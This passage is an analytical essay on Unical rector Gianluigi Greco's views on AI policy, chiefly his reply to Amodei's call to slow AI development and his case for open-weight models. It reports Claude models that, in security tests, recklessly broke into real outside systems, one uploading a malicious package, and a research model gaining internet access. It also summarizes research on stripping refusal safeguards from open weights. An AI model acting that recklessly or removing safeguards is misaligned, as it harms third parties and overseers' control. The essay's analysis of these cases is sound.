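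Greco also discussed AI's effect on education in an interview with Pierpaolo Olivito for CalabriaNews24, *Gianluigi Greco, il rettore dell'Unical si racconta*, published on 23 November. Asked about his own doubts as a student, he said that they helped him understand how much it matters to find someone to talk to. He added that Unical was hiring more counsellors, because anxiety or a sense of being lost can hold a student back more than a difficult exam. He did not connect this with chatbots, but it shows that he expects a university to provide more than instruction.

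### A CERN for AI

Some European researchers want a much larger public effort. CAIRNE, a European association of AI researchers, has long called for a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva, and the Nobel laureate Giorgio Parisi has recently backed the idea. Attardi also supports it. He wants a single physical centre that would pool money and give researchers the freedom to explore directions that companies neglect, and he rejects the usual European solution of a network of existing institutes. In the same exchange, Andrea Bolioli wrote that many colleagues would have been glad to see such a centre four years ago, instead of small, weak groups and minor projects.

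Like the pope, Attardi starts from power. He argues that a few American and Chinese companies set the direction of research because they can afford the computing infrastructure and attract the talent. As evidence, he cites patent shares of about 60% for China and 40% for the United States. These figures can't be right, since they leave nothing for Japan or South Korea, but his argument doesn't depend on them. He concludes that people must master the technology to control or steer it. Greco used almost the same words in a speech near Cosenza, saying that we must learn "to know, control and steer" AI.

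They differ on scale, at least in what Greco has proposed so far. The 2023 committee wanted more researchers, doctoral places across the country and specialised models, and the June decree would give every university a role. That approach works well for teaching AI but poorly for training a large general-purpose model, which needs thousands of chips working together and a team of engineers to run them. Dividing the same money among dozens of universities would not pay for either.

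A single centre has drawbacks too. Particle accelerators run for decades, while AI chips become outdated within a few years, so governments would have to keep paying to stay near the frontier. CERN also traditionally publishes its work openly. An AI centre that did the same would have to accept the risks of releasing highly capable open-weight models, but keeping its models secret would make it less useful to other researchers.

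Poorer regions would have a further reason to hesitate, because a European centre would probably draw researchers away from places like Calabria. In the November interview, Greco recalled that he once had the chance to continue his research at Oxford but chose to go home, although that looked like the harder option. He does not appear to have taken a public position on a CERN for AI. In principle, European universities could train the researchers and a common centre could provide their computers, but the 2024 strategy did not set aside a sum even for Italy's own models.

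## September 2026: the reply to Amodei's call to slow AI development

Greco has made one known statement on how fast the most capable AI systems should advance. On 14 September 2026 he responded to an appeal by Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, and called the idea of a pause or slowdown *velleitaria* (wishful), a word Italians use for ambitions that nobody has the means to carry out.

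### What Amodei asked for

Amodei asked for a slowdown, in which models become more capable at a lower pace, rather than a pause, which would stop that work for a time. Modica (2026), in *Bisogna rallentare l’AI*, quoted the appeal in Italian on 12 September: "we must slow the pace" at which companies increase the capabilities of their models. Amodei added that progress would still seem rapid. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, backed the call and said that slowing did not mean stopping. Il Post's *C’è da fidarsi dell’appello sulla sicurezza delle AI?* (2026) reported that he wanted to keep the abilities of AI systems from growing faster than the means of controlling them.

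Anthropic had raised the possibility of a pause three months earlier. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's 5 June dispatch, *Anthropic*, the company proposed a system through which the main developers could agree to slow or suspend work on the most advanced AI. Society would then have time to catch up, as would research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as their makers intend. Anthropic named "loss of control" as the danger. The June proposal may be why some Italian reports said Amodei had asked for a pause in September. His quoted words contain no such request, and in November he opposed a general pause.

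### Greco's argument

The known accounts of Greco's reply are short rewrites, mostly in indirect speech. Consuelo (2026), in *Greco, pause nello sviluppo IA velleitarie per l'innovazione*, wrote on 14 September that the proposal to slow down "appears" wishful to him. A day later Consuelo (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale, rallentare sviluppo è velleitario*, softened this to "could turn out" wishful. A third version, on Blasting News, ends with a stray note that the original text breaks off, which suggests that software generated it from someone else's article. All three give the same argument, probably because they share a source, but they are a poor guide to his exact words.

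Greco credited Amodei with putting AI on the public agenda and drawing in people beyond the specialists, but he considered a pause or slowdown wishful thinking, given how innovation works around the world. He preferred to steer innovation towards solutions that offer stronger guarantees, such as open-weight models, whose transparency lets scientists find vulnerabilities quickly. He said the risks were as concrete as the opportunities, and that governing them would take independent checks, clear rules and widespread skills. In his view, Europe had already chosen this approach and other countries should converge on it. He concluded that development keeps its value and meaning only if the person is at the centre.

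Greco objected that a slowdown would not happen, so his argument depends on that forecast being right. Nothing in these accounts suggests that he thought a slowdown would do harm.

### Whether a slowdown is feasible

Competition is the main reason to agree with him. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers and investors to its rivals, and a government that restrains its own industry may hand an advantage to another country. Il Post reported that American institutions were very reluctant to limit an industry they regard as strategic in the contest with China. In a second article, *Cosa vuol dire rallentare le AI* (2026), the newspaper judged that a slowdown would be difficult to achieve voluntarily, without laws.

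Anthropic had already accepted much of this in June, when it warned in a document that, without a way to coordinate, companies and governments would have to make hard safety decisions under competitive and geopolitical pressure. It concluded that somebody should build a coordination system, while Greco started from the same pressure and concluded that the effort should go elsewhere.

Game theory, Greco's own field, helps locate the disagreement. Suppose two companies must each choose whether to slow down or race. Each gets 3 points if both slow down and 1 if both race, and a company that slows down alone gets 0. The outcome depends on the reward for racing alone. If it is 4, each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 1. If it is 2, neither company gains by breaking an agreement to slow down, and the agreement can hold as long as each trusts the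 other to keep it. Inspections and penalties are ways to lower the reward from 4 to 2. Greco does not appear to have put it this way, but calling a slowdown wishful amounts to saying that nobody can lower the reward enough.

Leading companies have since shown that they can pause development temporarily. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

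OpenAI paused in response to an incident, so its pause is weak evidence about the pace of the industry. Anthropic's delay is closer to what Amodei had asked for, since no incident prompted it and its purpose was to improve security and alignment. Both cases count against the strongest reading of Greco's remark, that competition always prevents a company from holding back, but each company acted alone and only for weeks.

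In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, modelled Anthropic's decision to delay. Their median estimate was that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, about 5 to 7% of a six-week delay. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued in the meantime, and its rivals were free to carry on.

This estimate is good evidence for Greco's claim if he meant that one company cannot slow the field alone. It is much weaker evidence against a coordinated slowdown, because it concerns a delay that nobody else joined. It is also a model's forecast, which no one can check yet.

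Global competition is also a problem for Greco's alternative. If rivalry prevents governments from agreeing to slow down, it may also prevent them from converging on European rules. He could answer that rules are easier to accept than lost time, and that European law already binds any company that wants to sell in Europe, whatever the American and Chinese governments think. That is an advantage, but it helps less with a model that a company trains abroad and uses only in its own laboratories.

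### Independent checks

By November, Amodei and Greco agreed more than the word "wishful" suggests. Amodei outlined a law for the leading developers with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators working inside the laboratories. Greco had asked for such independent checks, under clear rules, in September.

Amodei went further by proposing that the government be able to block risky training and that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The waiting period would be a slowdown required by law, so Greco's objection applies to it, though with less force. If the law bound every American laboratory, they would no longer fear losing to each other, only to foreign rivals.

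The known reports do not record what Greco thinks should happen if independent inspectors find that a model is dangerous. An inspection achieves little beyond publicity unless somebody has the power to stop the company from training the model further. If somebody does, checks will sometimes slow development, and a person who supports them has accepted a slowdown in those cases. The AI Act provides part of this power, because the Commission can order a provider to withdraw a general-purpose model from the European market, but it does not make a company wait before building a stronger one.

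### Whose interests a slowdown would serve

Many people doubted the companies' motives. Il Post described the suspicion that a slowdown would let the leading American developers cut their spending and keep out new competitors. Anthropic was planning to go public by the end of the year, and some analysts expected a valuation of 2 trillion dollars. Quick support from Altman and Elon Musk made critics more wary, because both had been less scrupulous about safety than Amodei over the years. Talk of extremely powerful and dangerous models can also work as marketing, since it implies that the speaker has built one. The November plan drew a similar charge. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the industry they are supposed to restrain.

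Il Post noted, however, that Amodei had written about safety long before it could have helped a stock listing, and that the heads of these companies see models the public does not. The newspaper also reported that most experts consider the present danger of AI threatening humanity's existence to be close to zero. That doesn't settle the argument, because the appeal concerned the pace of future progress, and people need to prepare for a danger before it arrives.

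Amodei's proposal could be sound even if his company profits from it. Greco did not question Amodei's motives in the known reports, but suspicion of them supports his demand for independent checks, because it is a reason to have outsiders verify what the companies say about their models. Greco also has a stake in the open-weight models he prefers, because universities rarely have the money to train large models and depend on published ones for much of their research.

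### The argument for open-weight models

Greco argued that publishing a model's weights lets many scientists examine it, so somebody will find its vulnerabilities sooner. He called the result a democratisation of technological security.

The first step is correct. A researcher who uses a closed model through a company's website sees only its answers, and the company can change the model at any time. A researcher with the weights can examine the model's internals, repeat a test thousands of times and let colleagues reproduce the result.

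In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso, Syed and colleagues (2024) did work of this kind on 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single pattern of internal activity that largely determined whether it refused a harmful request. When they removed the pattern, the models stopped refusing, with little effect on their other abilities.

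Outside researchers found this important vulnerability because the weights were public. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can also use it to remove the model's safeguards.

Greco's second step resembles a familiar argument for open-source software, in which outsiders find a flaw in the public code, the developers fix it and users install the new version. This works because the flaw exposes users to attack, so most of them want the fix. But a safeguard that stops a model from helping to build a weapon protects other people from the user. Someone who wants that help will keep the old version or remove the safeguard. Even if the Commission ordered the model's withdrawal, every existing copy would remain.

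Developers can make tampering harder. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues (2025) removed texts on biological threats from the training data, so their models never learned the material. The 6.9-billion-parameter models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, but they could still use dangerous information when a user supplied it in the prompt. The method therefore helps most where the missing knowledge is hard to find elsewhere.

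The balance between scrutiny and risk depends on the model. Open weights offer a good deal of scrutiny at little risk for the specialised Italian models that the 2024 strategy proposed for town halls or hospitals. But if a model could give serious help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, a single release without adequate safeguards might do damage that no later discovery could undo. It is unclear from the reports whether Greco would treat the two kinds of model differently, as the European rules he praises do in their documentation duties.

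Open weights also make a slowdown harder, because once a strong model is public, developers anywhere can build on it and an agreement among a few companies covers less of the field. If governments followed Greco's advice on openness for the most capable models, his forecast about slowing down would be more likely to come true.

### The UIL lecture

A week after the reply, on 21 September, Greco gave a lecture at Unical for UIL, one of Italy's large trade union confederations. He spoke mainly about the mistakes people make in using and designing AI. Blasting News' *Rettore Greco* (2026) quotes his warning that with more advanced systems these could have "much more serious consequences than in the past". He therefore wanted systems that people can verify and a precise chain of control and responsibility.

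He told the union that AI should take over tasks that are "repetitive, monotonous, boring and alienating". According to CalabriaNews24, he expected this to free people for work that needs judgement, creativity and relationships with others. That may happen, but employers usually decide how the saved time is used, so this is the point for a union to negotiate.

Greco also spoke about physical safety, where he thinks AI can help prevent accidents. His example of good practice was a training programme rather than an AI system. Unical is preparing trainers in each department, who will then teach students, researchers and staff to work safely in its laboratories. The programme puts "widespread skills" into practice by keeping knowledge close to the people who face the danger.

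He also asked his audience to separate the media attention around AI from what the technology can do, and not to credit systems with capacities that depend on human design and use. The first request is good advice, provided it also applies to reports that understate what AI can do. The second is less convincing, for the same reason that the minister Bernini's remark about the programmer behind every algorithm is.

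### Human error and reckless models

In the same month, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which is a useful test of this view. It covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

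The misconfiguration fits Greco's account. Somebody made an error, the error reached other people's computers because the system was capable, and there is a clear chain of responsibility leading to Anthropic.

Anthropic found that the models' behaviour was a second cause. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The company judged this behaviour to be misaligned, though it found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

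Greco could also call the recklessness a design error, since Anthropic trained the models, but it needs a different remedy from the network error. An engineer can correct a network setting in an afternoon and check that the correction worked. Teaching a model to stop when the evidence changes is an open research problem, and a model that has not learned to do so will still be dangerous the next time someone misconfigures a network. The skills, controls and responsibilities Greco proposes would reduce network errors and identify who is accountable for a model's recklessness, but they would not by themselves make the model less reckless.

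### Which advanced risks Greco names

In the September reports, Greco cited vulnerabilities in AI models, as well as human and design errors whose effects grow as systems advance. He also called the technology's risks concrete but did not list them.

The reports do not mention AI systems that act against their makers' intentions, although Anthropic had given loss of control as its reason for the June proposal. They also do not mention the use of AI to build weapons, or AI that speeds up its own development, which Amodei's waiting period is meant to slow. Greco's remark about vulnerabilities may cover some kinds of misuse, but he did not name any. Keeping the person at the centre is the result that people worried about loss of control want, but the principle does not explain how to secure that result once systems can act on their own.

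This does not prove that Greco dismisses these dangers. Ntacalabria, which published both of Consuelo's articles, lists their reading times as one and two minutes. A reporter with so little space would probably keep the word "wishful" and cut a technical qualification.
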